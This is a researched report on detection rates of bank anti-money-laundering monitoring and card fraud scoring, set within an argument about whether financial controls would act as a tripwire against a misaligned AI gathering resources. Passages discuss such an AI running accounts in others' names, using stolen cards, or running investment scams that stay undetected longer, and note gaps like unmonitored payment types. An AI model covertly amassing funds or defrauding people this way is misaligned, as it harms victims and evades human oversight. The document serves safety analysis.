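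Researchers know every crime in a synthetic dataset, so they can count exactly what each detection method misses. Nobody can calculate the true false negative rate at a real bank, because nobody has a list of its undetected launderers. Synthetic data also allows a fair comparison, because every method can be tested on the same payments.

Tests with planted schemes can't establish how well a method would work at a real bank, because people invented the schemes and real criminals change their habits when a method starts to catch them. Hertha's result on unfamiliar patterns is encouraging for catching an AI, but people designed those patterns too, and modelled them on financial crime. The projects are good evidence that seeing more of the network helps, though the size of the benefit at real banks remains uncertain.

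### Where to set the threshold

With any of these methods, the bank must choose how high a score has to be before an analyst reviews the account. In the earlier hypothetical bank, criminals control 100 of the million accounts. The software scores every account once a year. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for innocent accounts and on 3 for criminal accounts. An analyst can review 1,600 alerts a year, at about an hour each.

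| Threshold | Criminal accounts flagged | Criminal accounts missed | Innocent accounts flagged | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 50 | 50 | 1,350 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 | 69 | 31 | 6,209 | 3.9 |
| 2.0 | 84 | 16 | 22,748 | 14.3 |

Lowering the threshold from 3.0 to 2.5 catches 19 more criminals and creates 4,859 more false alarms, about 256 for each extra criminal. Lowering it again to 2.0 catches only 15 more, with about 1,100 more false alarms for each. The bank would then need 14 analysts instead of one and would still miss 16 criminals.

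Better software could catch more criminal accounts without adding false alarms, which moving the threshold can't do. If the software raised the criminal accounts' average score from 3 to 4, a threshold of 3.0 would catch 84 of them, with the same 1,350 false alarms and a single analyst.

TD Bank faced a choice of this kind when staff reviewed its monitoring of cash machine withdrawals in high-risk countries. The bank's list of countries was out of date. According to FinCEN, adding all the missing countries would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250 per cent, so staff recommended updating the list and changing another setting to bring alerts back down. At an earlier meeting, senior managers had approved only changes that would not increase false positives.

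In 2018 the bank already had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts, and staff were handling fewer than 60 per cent within the target time. When a senior executive raised concerns, the bank's global head of anti-money-laundering responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". If an AI's account had triggered an alert at this bank, the alert could have gone unread for months.

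### Could AI systems review the alerts?

Banks could set lower thresholds if software did more of the reviewing. Bretton AI, which sells AI services to banks, released L1 AML Bench to test this. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports that the company gave 14 leading AI models 79 first-line investigations, the kind an analyst carries out after an alert. A model passed a case only if it correctly decided whether to escalate it and wrote an accurate record that could withstand scrutiny.

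The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43 per cent of the cases. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 40 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 37 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 34 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol 33 per cent. The test had only 79 cases, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way, and the order of these five means little. There were 24 cases that no model passed. The average pass rate was 13 per cent in cases with ten or more counterparties (the people and firms on the other side of the payments).

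For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70 per cent of wrong decisions came from misjudging the evidence rather than getting the data wrong. A model could spot the warning signs in an account and still conclude that the account was not suspicious.

To help expose an AI gathering resources, a reviewer has to escalate the right cases, even if the paperwork is imperfect. The models did better at this than at the paperwork, agreeing with human analysts' decisions 65 per cent of the time. But if the only options are to escalate a case or close it, a coin toss would agree with the analysts half the time. Eight of the models also missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated innocent cases, which is the worse error if the purpose is to raise an alarm.

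These results come from a company with a commercial interest in how banks use AI, and they measure agreement with human analysts, who also make mistakes. Models might still be useful for ranking alerts by urgency while people make the decisions. But these results suggest that a bank that let current models close alerts unsupervised would miss some of the cases its software had correctly flagged.

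### Payments that nobody monitored

All the error rates so far concern payments that the software examines. Detection fails when the software examines a bad payment and doesn't flag it. If the software never examines the payment, the failure is one of coverage, and the software's accuracy makes no difference.

In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme and to launder money. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* states that the bank did not monitor 92 per cent of its total transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. FinCEN gives a figure of over 80 per cent, but only for certain types of transaction. The bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account.

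The share of criminal activity that monitoring software finds is the share that passes through monitored payments, multiplied by the fraction of that activity the software flags. If crime at TD Bank had been spread across payments in proportion to their volume, only 8 per cent of it would have passed through monitored payments. Software that flagged 80 per cent of that activity would have found 6.4 per cent of the total, and perfect software would have found 8 per cent. Crime is not spread so evenly, and employees' own referrals would have caught some of it, but no improvement in the algorithm could have made up for leaving so many payments unmonitored.

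The gap affected the payments an AI would be most likely to use. The bank's software could not examine 98 per cent of domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House, the network that carries American wages and bill payments. The bank also did not properly monitor more than $100 billion sent through payment apps such as Venmo and PayPal. Someone who earned money and paid bills online could have used the bank for years without its software checking most of the payments against any scenario.

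Staff knew about parts of the problem. In 2012 employees proposed a scenario for monitoring domestic clearing house transfers, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal assessment in 2017 reported that the bank was not actively monitoring these transfers. Later assessments wrongly stated that it was, because nobody had tested which payments the software covered.

Money was a large part of the reason. TD Bank spent far less on these controls than its peers, and monitoring more transactions meant more alerts for its overstretched staff. In 2020 it planned to include payments through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, in certain monitoring scenarios for terrorist financing, but dropped the plan because it would have produced too many alerts. Staff asked for a separate scenario instead, which the bank introduced in February 2023, nearly six years after it began offering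 Zelle. When it compared its old software with a replacement in 2023, it estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff to handle the alerts.

Such gaps allowed a supposed heating and air-conditioning company to pass more than $3.5 million in suspicious transactions through its accounts at the bank in the nine months from July 2023, including hundreds of purchases of air tickets and visa services. The company had told the bank that its annual sales would be no more than $500,000, so even a crude rule comparing its payments with that figure would have raised an alert. The bank filed a report only after law enforcement prompted it. In all, three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, and five employees helped one of them.

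TD Bank agreed to pay about $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case and $1.3 billion to FinCEN, with smaller penalties from two other regulators counting towards those sums (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The bank also had to hire an independent consultant to search its old transactions for suspicious activity that it should have reported. Stored records were therefore still of some use even though nobody had monitored the payments at the time. Such a search could uncover an AI's old accounts, but probably years too late to serve as an early warning.

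Bank of America, the country's second-largest bank, had gaps similar to TD Bank's. In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found that the bank's system had failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) adds that the bank knew for years that it was failing to pass potentially suspicious activity to investigators. FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty, which includes the OCC's $750 million, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*.

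Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that the Treasury found Bank of America relied heavily on law enforcement inquiries and warnings from other financial institutions, instead of its own systems, to identify suspicious activity. Such tips can expose a launderer whom the police are already pursuing, but a tripwire is meant to catch an AI that nobody yet suspects, and outside tips would help little with that.

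Regulators punish the worst failures, so two enforcement cases can't show what share of payments a typical bank monitors. But both banks are among the ten largest in the country, and their problems lasted for years even though regulators examined them regularly. The third premise of the tripwire argument, that monitoring flags what the AI does, may not hold even at a large, closely supervised bank.

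### A proposed change to the US rules

FinCEN (2026) proposed in April to rewrite the rules for anti-money-laundering programmes. The new rule would cover 11 kinds of firm, including banks, casinos, insurers and money transmitters, but not cloud computing providers. The proposal replaces one from July 2024, which many banks and other commenters had criticized as prescriptive and burdensome.

The main change would let firms move staff and money from lower-risk customers and activities to higher-risk ones. Regulators would also have to distinguish between a badly designed programme and a well-designed one that a firm carries out poorly. FinCEN says examiners and auditors should not substitute their own subjective judgement for a firm's reasonable assessment of its risks. Bank supervisors would have to notify and consult FinCEN before taking significant action against a firm.

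FinCEN accepted comments on the new rule until 9 June 2026. Its October order against Bank of America still describes the existing programme requirements, which suggests that the new rule had not replaced them by then. However, the order concerns conduct up to July 2025, so it may describe those requirements only because they applied at the time.

The proposal could help or hinder the search for a misaligned AI. Analysts who spend less time on routine false alarms could investigate difficult cases properly, and a bank could put the savings into network methods. But an AI using an ordinary person's account would probably look like a low-risk customer and so get less attention. Relying more on banks' own judgement is also risky. TD Bank told a regulator that it had left domestic clearing house transfers unmonitored because it had historically rated them low risk, but later could find no document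 to support that. According to FinCEN, the bank began to address its coverage gaps only after one of its regulators became aware of them.

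## How much bank controls miss, and what the estimates measure

The TD Bank and Bank of America cases show how badly monitoring can fail at a single bank, but not how much crime the whole system misses. People who think the controls are hopeless usually cite the interdiction rate, which is the share of estimated criminal proceeds that authorities seize or confiscate. It ranges from about 0.1 to 3.3 per cent, depending on the study. Authorities can take only a fraction of the criminal money that banks notice, so the rate doesn't measure how much banks notice. An AI could collect funds with very little risk of exposure if banks noticed so small a share, but investigators' records suggest that they notice far more than 3 per cent.

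### Where the interdiction rates come from

The most quoted rate is 0.2 per cent, from a report for the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. Pietschmann and Walker (2011), in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, started from US State Department data on money that authorities had seized in connection with laundering. It came to about $3.1 billion in 2010 or the latest year available. They divided this by $1.6 trillion, their best estimate of the money available for laundering worldwide in 2009:

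$3.1 billion ÷ $1.6 trillion ≈ 0.19 per cent.

Both numbers are uncertain. The seizures took place in 38 of the 62 countries in the data, and North America accounted for more than 80 per cent of the total. The rate therefore divides mostly North American seizures by a worldwide estimate of criminal money. That estimate, $1.6 trillion, combines earlier studies and has a range of $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion, which would put the rate between 0.13 and 0.26 per cent. Pietschmann and Walker ask readers to treat the totals with caution.

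Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) gives a rate more than five times as high. Europol, the EU's police agency, asked the national offices that recover criminal assets how much they had frozen and confiscated between 2010 and 2014. Twenty-one offices supplied figures for frozen assets and 15 for confiscated ones. Europol extrapolated from these to estimate that €2.4 billion was frozen and €1.2 billion confiscated across the EU each year. An outside research project had estimated that illicit markets in the EU generate about €110 billion a year, so the rates are 2.2 per cent for freezing and 1.1 per cent for confiscation.

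Europol's rates are higher than the UN's mainly because Europol used a much smaller estimate of criminal proceeds, 0.9 per cent of GDP, while Pietschmann and Walker put them at 3.6 per cent. If Europol had used 3.6 per cent, the same confiscations would have given a rate of 0.25 per cent. In a footnote, Europol explains the difference by saying that it divided by all criminal proceeds and not only by the part that criminals launder, but dividing by that larger total would make its rates lower, not higher.

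Europol also left the highest and lowest figures out of its averages. This is a sensible precaution with patchy data, but in every year of the survey, one office reported confiscating more than €1.2 billion, Europol's estimate for the entire EU. Those top figures average €2.2 billion a year, which is 2 per cent of the €110 billion before counting any other office. They may be so high because, as Europol notes, some offices supplied running totals instead of annual amounts.

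The legal consultant Ronald Pol compared individual countries in a 2018 study, *Uncomfortable truths?*. In *Ron Pol details his research*, he gives the range as 0.1 to 3.3 per cent and adds that the top rate, New Zealand's, is too high because the estimate of criminal money there omitted important categories. The study did not include the United States, but Pol separately calculates a US rate of about 1.2 per cent, based on the $4.4–4.6 billion that authorities took through forfeiture in 2014 and an official estimate of $364 billion in annual criminal proceeds. This rate is probably too high as well, since the $364 billion excludes tax evasion and public corruption, among other crimes. The US forfeiture total also casts doubt on the UN's figure, because it is more than Pietschmann and Walker had counted for the whole world a few years earlier. The definitions differ, but their count of seizures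 probably missed a lot.

Pol's most quoted claim comes from a later paper, *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which puts the policy's effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the calculation, in which authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money a year, while firms spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or over $100 for each dollar recovered. The calculation counts only intercepted money, so it leaves out any effect from criminals whom banks turn away or who give up. Pol also concedes that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings "cannot be definitive", but people who quote the 0.1 per cent often omit this caveat.

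| Estimate | Money taken per year | Estimated criminal money per year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschmann and Walker, world | $3.1 billion seized | $1.6 trillion | 0.2% |
| Europol, EU | €1.2 billion confiscated | €110 billion | 1.1% |
| Pol, United States | $4.4–4.6 billion forfeited | $364 billion | 1.2–1.3% |
| *Anti-money laundering*, world | $3 billion intercepted | $3 trillion | 0.1% |

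### Criticism of the figures, and of the system

The criminologist Michael Levi, who has studied these controls since the 1980s, distrusts both the totals and how people use them. In *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, Levi (2020) calls the global estimates "facts by repetition" and cites the UN's report as an example. Europol's rates have also been repeated. Wahl's *Commission Assesses EU’s Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime* reports that the European Commission gave them in June 2020 as about 2 per cent frozen and 1 per cent confiscated. The survey data were by then six to ten years old.

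Levi points out that nobody knows how much of their income offenders save. A dealer who spends everything on rent and food leaves nothing to confiscate, however closely the bank watches. Recovering assets can also take years, so authorities often confiscate money from crimes committed in earlier years. Dividing a year's confiscations by that year's criminal proceeds therefore compares money from different sets of crimes. Assessors from other governments count a country's reports, prosecutions and confiscations, but they assume that its controls prevent crime and don't measure the effect. Levi thinks this confuses activity with outcomes. A country can file more reports and prosecute more people without having any less crime.

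Still, Levi finds no basis for concluding that the controls have substantially reduced any type of crime. Judge and Kashyap (2024) assessed the American system in several ways in *Anti-Money Laundering*. They also found its effectiveness hard to measure, but they see plenty of room for improvement.

In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, the fullest recent review, Nazzari and Reuter (2025) find no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. They blame governments that pushed for the system but didn't implement critical parts of it, banks that repeatedly failed to meet their obligations, and weak supervision. Maryland Today's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* quotes Reuter calling the results "somewhere between disappointing and wretched", and reports that authorities recover less than 5 per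 cent of the money.

According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), Nazzari and Reuter do find in their review that reports from banks and other firms frequently support investigations of drug traffickers, human smugglers and other criminals by adding details or corroborating evidence. So banks do notice some of these people, though often in cases that the police are already pursuing.

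### Why an interdiction rate is not a false negative rate

Before authorities can take criminal money because of a bank's controls, the bank has to flag it, someone has to act on the flag, and investigators have to find the money and win it in court. Measured by value,

interdiction rate = share flagged × share acted on × share recovered.

Suppose banks flag 40 per cent of criminal money, authorities act on 5 per cent of what the banks flag, and they recover 10 per cent of the money in those cases. The interdiction rate is 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent, the same as the UN's estimate. The banks' false negative rate is 60 per cent, but someone who mistook the interdiction rate for the detection rate would put it at 99.8 per cent.

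These inputs are purely illustrative, and very different ones give the same result:

| Flagged | Acted on | Recovered | Interdiction rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% | 10% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 40% | 5% | 10% | 0.2% | 60% |
| 4% | 50% | 10% | 0.2% | 96% |
| 0.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

An interdiction rate of 0.2 per cent can therefore occur with excellent monitoring or with almost none. If authorities acted on half of the flagged money in the second row instead of a twentieth, the rate would rise tenfold to 2 per cent, even though the banks had flagged no more money.

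The later steps vary widely in practice. FinCEN runs a programme that helps victims of online fraud recover money, often by working with governments abroad. In fiscal 2025 victims and police reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to it, and its partners froze $182.2 million, about half. These cases required no detection because the victim already knew which payment was fraudulent. They show how much authorities can freeze when they know where to look and act quickly, though they are not typical of criminal money.

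Pietschmann and Walker were struck that authorities seize more than 20 per cent of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40 per cent of its cocaine, but so little of the money. They wondered whether launderers were much smarter than traffickers or whether something was wrong with the controls. Another possible explanation is that seizing money takes extra steps. Customs officers seize cocaine when they find it, but a bank that notices a suspicious payment may file a report and let the money go.

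A bank can also detect a suspicious payment when there is hardly any money to seize. Maryland Today describes a retiree whose bank closed her account after a suspicious $10,000 deposit and told her she was a criminal. Her lawyer determined that she was a victim of identity theft and probably of money laundering. The account held only a few dollars, so seizing all of it would not have noticeably changed any interdiction rate. The bank also blamed the wrong person, which is an obvious risk if an AI operates an account in someone else's name.

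The formula is still too simple. Police seize some criminal money without any help from a bank, such as cash in a car, and the published rates include it. In that respect, the rates overstate how much bank controls catch. An AI that earned its money honestly would have no criminal proceeds, so the calculation would leave it out.

Interdiction rates show that criminals usually keep their money. An AI that had gathered funds would probably keep them too, unless its activity attracted far more enforcement effort than an ordinary launderer's. The rates therefore support sceptics who doubt that the checks would block the funds, but they are very weak evidence about whether anyone would notice the activity.

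### The reports in investigators' files

Another way to judge what banks notice is to check whether they had reported people who are now under investigation. IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) does this for the US tax agency's criminal investigations. The Act requires SARs, cash reports and a few other filings. In fiscal 2025, 88.6 per cent of the investigations the agency opened had at least one such filing on the main subject, and 79.7 per cent had a SAR. If these people were typical criminals and the filings came before the investigations, banks and other firms would be missing only about one offender in five.

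Yet only 11.7 per cent of the investigations began from a filing. Of those, 89.3 per cent began from a SAR, or about 10.4 per cent of all investigations. Among the investigations that began from something else, such as a tip or another case, roughly 77 per cent had a SAR on the main subject, meaning that a firm had reported the person at some point.

A press release from the IRS (2026) gives a generous account of this share, about one case in nine, when it quotes the head of criminal investigation, Guy Ficco, calling the data "often the first signal that something isn't right". FinCEN reports that 86 per cent of users who answered a survey said the data had been used to open a new investigation or examination. A user can say so even if this happened in only one of many cases, and FinCEN warns that the survey's low response rate may limit its usefulness.

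The FBI's shares are much lower:

| FBI programme | Active investigations linked to a SAR or cash report |
|---|---|
| Organized crime and drugs | 47.6% |
| Complex financial crime | 38.8% |
| Transnational organized crime (foreign terrorist organizations) | 32.8% |
| Public corruption | 27.4% |
| International terrorism | 15.1% |

The two agencies may not be counting the same thing. The FBI's figures appear to cover reports from fiscal 2025 alone, while the tax agency doesn't specify a period, and a longer period would include more reports. The share of cases with a filing also varies by type of crime. Between fiscal 2023 and 2025, 99 per cent of the tax agency's cases of refund fraud and similar false claims had a filing on the main subject, against 63 per cent of its cases of employment tax evasion. An employer who underpays payroll taxes may have bank statements that look much like any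 other employer's.

These shares cannot be converted directly into a false negative rate, mainly because they exclude offenders whom nobody has detected. For example, banks might have reported 300 of 1,000 launderers. Investigators search the reports, so they are more likely to pursue someone who appears in them. They might open cases on 80 of the 300 reported launderers and 20 of the other 700. Eighty per cent of their cases would then involve a SAR, so banks would seem to miss only 20 per cent of launderers when they had missed 70 per cent.

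Some reports may also follow an inquiry instead of preceding it. US law enforcement agencies can ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for people under suspicion. In fiscal 2025 they made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. A request gives a bank good reason to look at the customer again and file a SAR. TD Bank reported the supposed heating company only after law enforcement prompted it. The tax agency's figures don't show how often the report came before the inquiry.

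Many filings also don't reflect any particular suspicion. A cash report requires none, and 66.8 per cent of the tax agency's investigations had one on the main subject. The median amounts in these reports were $12,000 to $12,543, just over the $10,000 threshold, and a busy restaurant could bank that much in a day. A SAR should indicate real suspicion, but Levi suspects that many are filed out of "blind obedience to rules" or fear of punishment rather than a belief that someone should act. RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* raises the question of whether resources now spent on submitting and analysing "low value reports" should go to real-time information sharing instead.

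US firms filed 18.4 million SARs between fiscal 2022 and 2025, so some suspects would have one by chance, possibly about something unrelated to the crime. Interpreting the 79.7 per cent requires the same figure for similar people who were not under investigation, which neither agency publishes. If only 5 per cent of those people had a SAR, then having one would be a strong sign of offending, but at 50 per cent it would indicate little more than frequent use of banks.

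### What false negative rates the evidence permits

Taken at face value, the miss rates in the case files range from 20 per cent, for SARs in the tax agency's investigations, to 85 per cent, for the FBI's terrorism cases. The true rate for all offenders is probably above 20 per cent, because the files leave out offenders who haven't been caught and may include reports that banks filed after an inquiry.

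Very high miss rates are harder to reconcile with the tax agency's data. If banks and other firms had filed SARs on only 1 per cent of offenders before anyone investigated them, a SAR would have to make an investigation about 390 times as likely for 79.7 per cent of investigations to involve one. The factor would be about 35 if firms had reported 10 per cent of offenders, and about 6 if they had reported 40 per cent. SARs do attract investigators, but only about a tenth of the cases began from one, so a factor in the hundreds is difficult to believe. SARs that were prompted by inquiries or concerned unrelated matters could still account for part of the 79.7 per cent.

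The evidence is therefore consistent with a false negative rate from about 20 per cent to somewhat over 90 per cent, and it fits the middle of that range better than either end. This is much better than the 99.8 per cent suggested by a careless reading of the UN's estimate, but the range is too wide for either side to be confident about what would happen to an AI's account.

To work as a tripwire, though, a SAR must prompt someone to start investigating. Only 10.4 per cent of the tax agency's investigations started from a SAR, and there are surely more offenders than investigations. If the agency investigated one offender in four, SARs would have led it to 2.6 per cent of offenders. Other agencies also open cases from SARs, so the overall share could be higher. But for the crimes this agency pursues, SARs that later prove useful seem to be much more common than SARs that start an investigation.

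Nobody can narrow the range to a single figure, partly because the rate varies with the bank and the type of fraud. A bank that monitors 8 per cent of its payments by volume has a different rate from one that monitors nearly all of them, and refund fraud leaves different traces from payroll fraud. The rate also depends on whether it counts criminals or money. Suppose a bank flags one launderer who moves $10 million and misses nine who each move $10,000, a group that would include an AI running small accounts. The bank has missed 90 per cent of the criminals but less than 1 per cent of the money.

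A bank could in principle measure how many criminals its software misses by thoroughly investigating a random sample of unflagged customers, but the sample would have to be impractically large. At the hypothetical bank with a million accounts, the software missed 20 criminal accounts among 989,921 unflagged ones, so investigators would have to examine about 50,000 customers, on average, to find one criminal. They would also have to recognize the criminal from the evidence, which the bank's own analysts don't always do. Finding a misaligned AI would take an even larger sample.

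## Fraud scoring by card networks and payment processors

Banks rarely find out which launderers they missed, but they usually find out about stolen cards because the owners complain. Payment firms use those complaints to train software to approve or decline each purchase. This software would check every purchase a misaligned AI made with card details it had stolen, but would find little sign of fraud if the AI had earned its money honestly.

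### How software scores a payment

When someone pays a shop online by card, the request goes to a payment processor, a company that handles card payments for shops. The processor sends it through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that supplied the card. The processor and the issuer can each score the payment for risk and stop it.

According to Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of fraud detection at the large payment processor, the company's software checks more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under a tenth of a second. Some concern the buyer, such as whether the cardholder's name fits the email address. Others concern the device, such as how many cards have paid from its internet address. A high number may mean that a thief is testing stolen card numbers, although the address could also belong to a student hall. The software also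 considers the merchant, the amount, the delivery address and how quickly payments follow one another.

Links to past fraud are especially useful to a processor that serves many businesses. Stripe's *Fraud prevention and risk management vendor RFP template* gives a 92 per cent chance that its network has already seen a given card. Bakouch explains in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* that when the software blocks a stolen card at one business, it flags the same device and internet address at every other business on the network, including for other payment methods. Failed attempts at different shops therefore count against whoever made them. The tripwire argument depends on attempts being linked in this way, but here software links them, and a person may not be told.

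Stripe began with logistic regression, but by 2022 it had moved to a neural network, which can learn combinations of features that nobody specified. When its engineers added a feature showing whether a business was under a distributed attack, the feature helped less than they expected because the model had already learned to recognize the pattern.

The model's output is in effect a probability of fraud. Stripe estimates that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that its software wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of legitimate payments. In a million payments, that would be 1,000 frauds and 999 wrongly blocked payments, so even if the software caught every fraud, only about half of the payments it blocked would be fraudulent. That is still much higher than the 0.8 per cent precision of the hypothetical bank's monitoring, because fraud is ten times as common here as criminal accounts were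 at that bank and the false positive rate is a tenth as high.

### When to decline a payment

A firm has to turn the probability into a decision, and it can be wrong in two ways. Let *p* be the probability that the payment is fraudulent, *L* the firm's loss if it approves a fraudulent payment, and *C* the cost of refusing an honest customer. Approving the payment costs *pL* on average, and declining it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. The firm should decline when

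*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ (*L* + *C*).

Kount, a fraud prevention company, gives the example of a pizza shop with an average sale of $50. Refusing an honest customer costs the shop an estimated $150, because the customer may never come back. If a fraudulent order costs the shop the full $50, it should decline only when the probability of fraud exceeds 150 ÷ 200, or 75 per cent. The same cost of refusal gives very different thresholds for more expensive goods:

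| Purchase | Loss if fraudulent | Cost of refusing an honest customer | Decline above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | $50 | $150 | 75% |
| Laptop | $1,000 | $150 | 13% |
| Rented computing power | $5,000 | $150 | 3% |

The pizza shop should accept even some orders that are probably fraudulent, while a seller of computing power, which has more to lose on each sale, should refuse even some buyers who are probably honest. Firms don't know these costs exactly, and Stripe advises those that use its risk score, which runs from 0 to 99, to test possible thresholds on their own past payments.

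Firms can also ask for more proof, for example by sending a one-time passcode to the cardholder's phone. Suppose asking for a passcode stops 90 per cent of fraudulent laptop purchases and costs the shop an average of $5 per honest customer, because a few abandon the purchase. The shop then does best to approve purchases with a fraud probability below about 0.6 per cent, decline those above about 59 per cent, and ask for a passcode in between. Without passcodes, it would have declined everything above 13 per cent. The passcode may also alert the cardholder that someone else is trying to use the card.

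Strong authentication seems to work well for cards. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank report that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), where the law doesn't require such authentication (EBA, 2025). Payments abroad differ in other ways too, so authentication may not explain the whole gap. Criminals have also adapted by tricking people into revealing their passcodes, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body. An AI that writes persuasively might be able to do the same.

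The *L* in the rule is the loss to the firm making the decision, which may be much smaller than the total loss. The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* shows that in 2023 merchants bore 49.9 per cent of losses from US debit card fraud, issuers 28.3 per cent and cardholders 21.8 per cent. An issuer that expected to bear 28.3 per cent of the loss on a $1,000 laptop bought fraudulently would set *L* at $283. If refusing an honest customer cost the issuer $150, its threshold for refusing the purchase would be 35 per cent instead of 13. According to PwC Legal, cardholders' share of card losses in Europe ranged from 12 per cent to over 87 per cent depending on the country, so some issuers have a much stronger financial reason than others to stop fraud.

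### Why fraud software learns faster

A cardholder who sees an unfamiliar payment usually disputes it, and the dispute labels the payment fraudulent. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* explains that Stripe gets these labels directly from its payment system and the card networks, so merchants don't have to supply them. Stripe also receives fraud reports from the networks and early notices of disputes, which can identify a fraudulent payment before the formal dispute begins.

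The company can then retrain its models quickly. It was already training and evaluating new ones every day in 2018, according to Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. The later move to a neural network cut training time by over 85 per cent, to less than two hours. If an AI found a new way to use stolen cards, its first victims' complaints would help the software recognize the method, even if the software had no concept of a misaligned AI.

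Anti-money-laundering software, which learns mostly from analysts' decisions, has no comparable source of labels. No victim reports the crime to the launderer's bank, and courts may take years to settle whether the analysts were right, if they ever do. The financial incentives also differ. A payment firm that misses fraud soon loses money to disputes, while TD Bank saved money by leaving most of its payments unmonitored for years before the authorities found out.

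The labels from disputes are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Some customers dispute purchases they really made. A declined payment never leads to a dispute, so the firm may not learn that it refused an honest customer. A firm can check by approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally decline, but it has to pay for any that turn out to be fraudulent.

In card testing, thieves make payments to find out which stolen cards still work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview with a Stripe executive, reports that Stripe's detection of card testing rose from 59 to 97 per cent when the company introduced a model that considers recent activity by the buyer, card, device and merchant together. The Stack describes what appears to be the same result as a 64 per cent improvement, which is the relative increase from 59 to 97. The result is Stripe's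 own and covers only one type of fraud. It doesn't include the number of honest payments the new model blocked, and Stripe can count only the attacks it eventually identified.

### How much fraud gets through

UK Finance has the most useful national figures because it counts prevented fraud as well as losses. In 2025 British banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment, while criminals took £703 million. The banks therefore stopped about 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take, a false negative rate of about 30 per cent by value. The prevented total is less certain than the losses, since a bank may block a payment without confirming that it was fraudulent. For money laundering, the evidence allowed a false negative rate anywhere from about 20 to over 90 per cent.

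A fraud check that misses 30 per cent of thefts is more likely to notice an AI making repeated attempts than to block all of them. If each attempt had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, an AI that made five would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵), and the banks would have a 99.8 per cent chance of stopping at least one (1 − 0.3⁵). Real attempts aren't independent, because a blocked payment makes later ones from the same device look more suspicious.

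Elsewhere, official and industry bodies publish fraud losses but not the amount of fraud that firms prevented. The worldwide loss figure comes from *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), a release from the trade publication Nilson Report.

| Payments | Year | Fraud losses | Share of payment value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards worldwide (Nilson Report) | 2024 | $33.4 billion | 0.064% |
| US debit cards from larger issuers (Federal Reserve Board) | 2023 | – | 0.176% |
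| UK-issued cards (UK Finance) | 2025 | £595 million | 0.057% |
| All payments in the European Economic Area (EBA) | 2024 | €4.2 billion | 0.002% |

These shares divide fraud by all payments, nearly all of which are honest, so they do not measure the proportion of fraud that checks miss. The European share is low partly because it includes large transfers between businesses. For remote card payments alone, the Kansas City Fed calculates a European rate of about 0.10 per cent in 2023, compared with 0.19 per cent in Australia and a higher rate still on US debit cards. The overall US debit card rate has more than doubled from 0.078 per cent in 2011, so faster learning has not been enough to reduce fraud there.

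British criminals now take less from each card but use more cards. The average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases reached a record 3.8 million. An AI that stole this way would leave many victims, each with a reason to call the bank. But each call would be one of millions, and the caller would report an unfamiliar payment without knowing that an AI was responsible.

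UK Finance also counts cases in which criminals get past identity checks by using stolen or fake documents to open card accounts in other people's names. In 2025, 21,141 such cases led to losses, which totalled £16.1 million. The person named on the account may not find out until a bill or a debt collector's letter arrives.

### Victims who don't know they are victims

In authorised fraud, criminals trick the account holder into making the payment. The customer, device and passcode are all genuine, so the software has far fewer signs of fraud to detect. British losses from authorised fraud rose 19 per cent in 2025 to £576 million, while unauthorised losses fell 5 per cent. Investment scams accounted for £221 million. They often begin with small payments that don't look unusual, and a customer who believes in the investment is likely to ignore the bank's warnings.

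Victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realize what has happened, according to UK Finance. Until they do, they don't complain to the bank, so their payments aren't labeled as fraud in the data used by the scoring software. An AI that raised money this way could therefore operate for much longer before a victim exposed it than one that used stolen cards.

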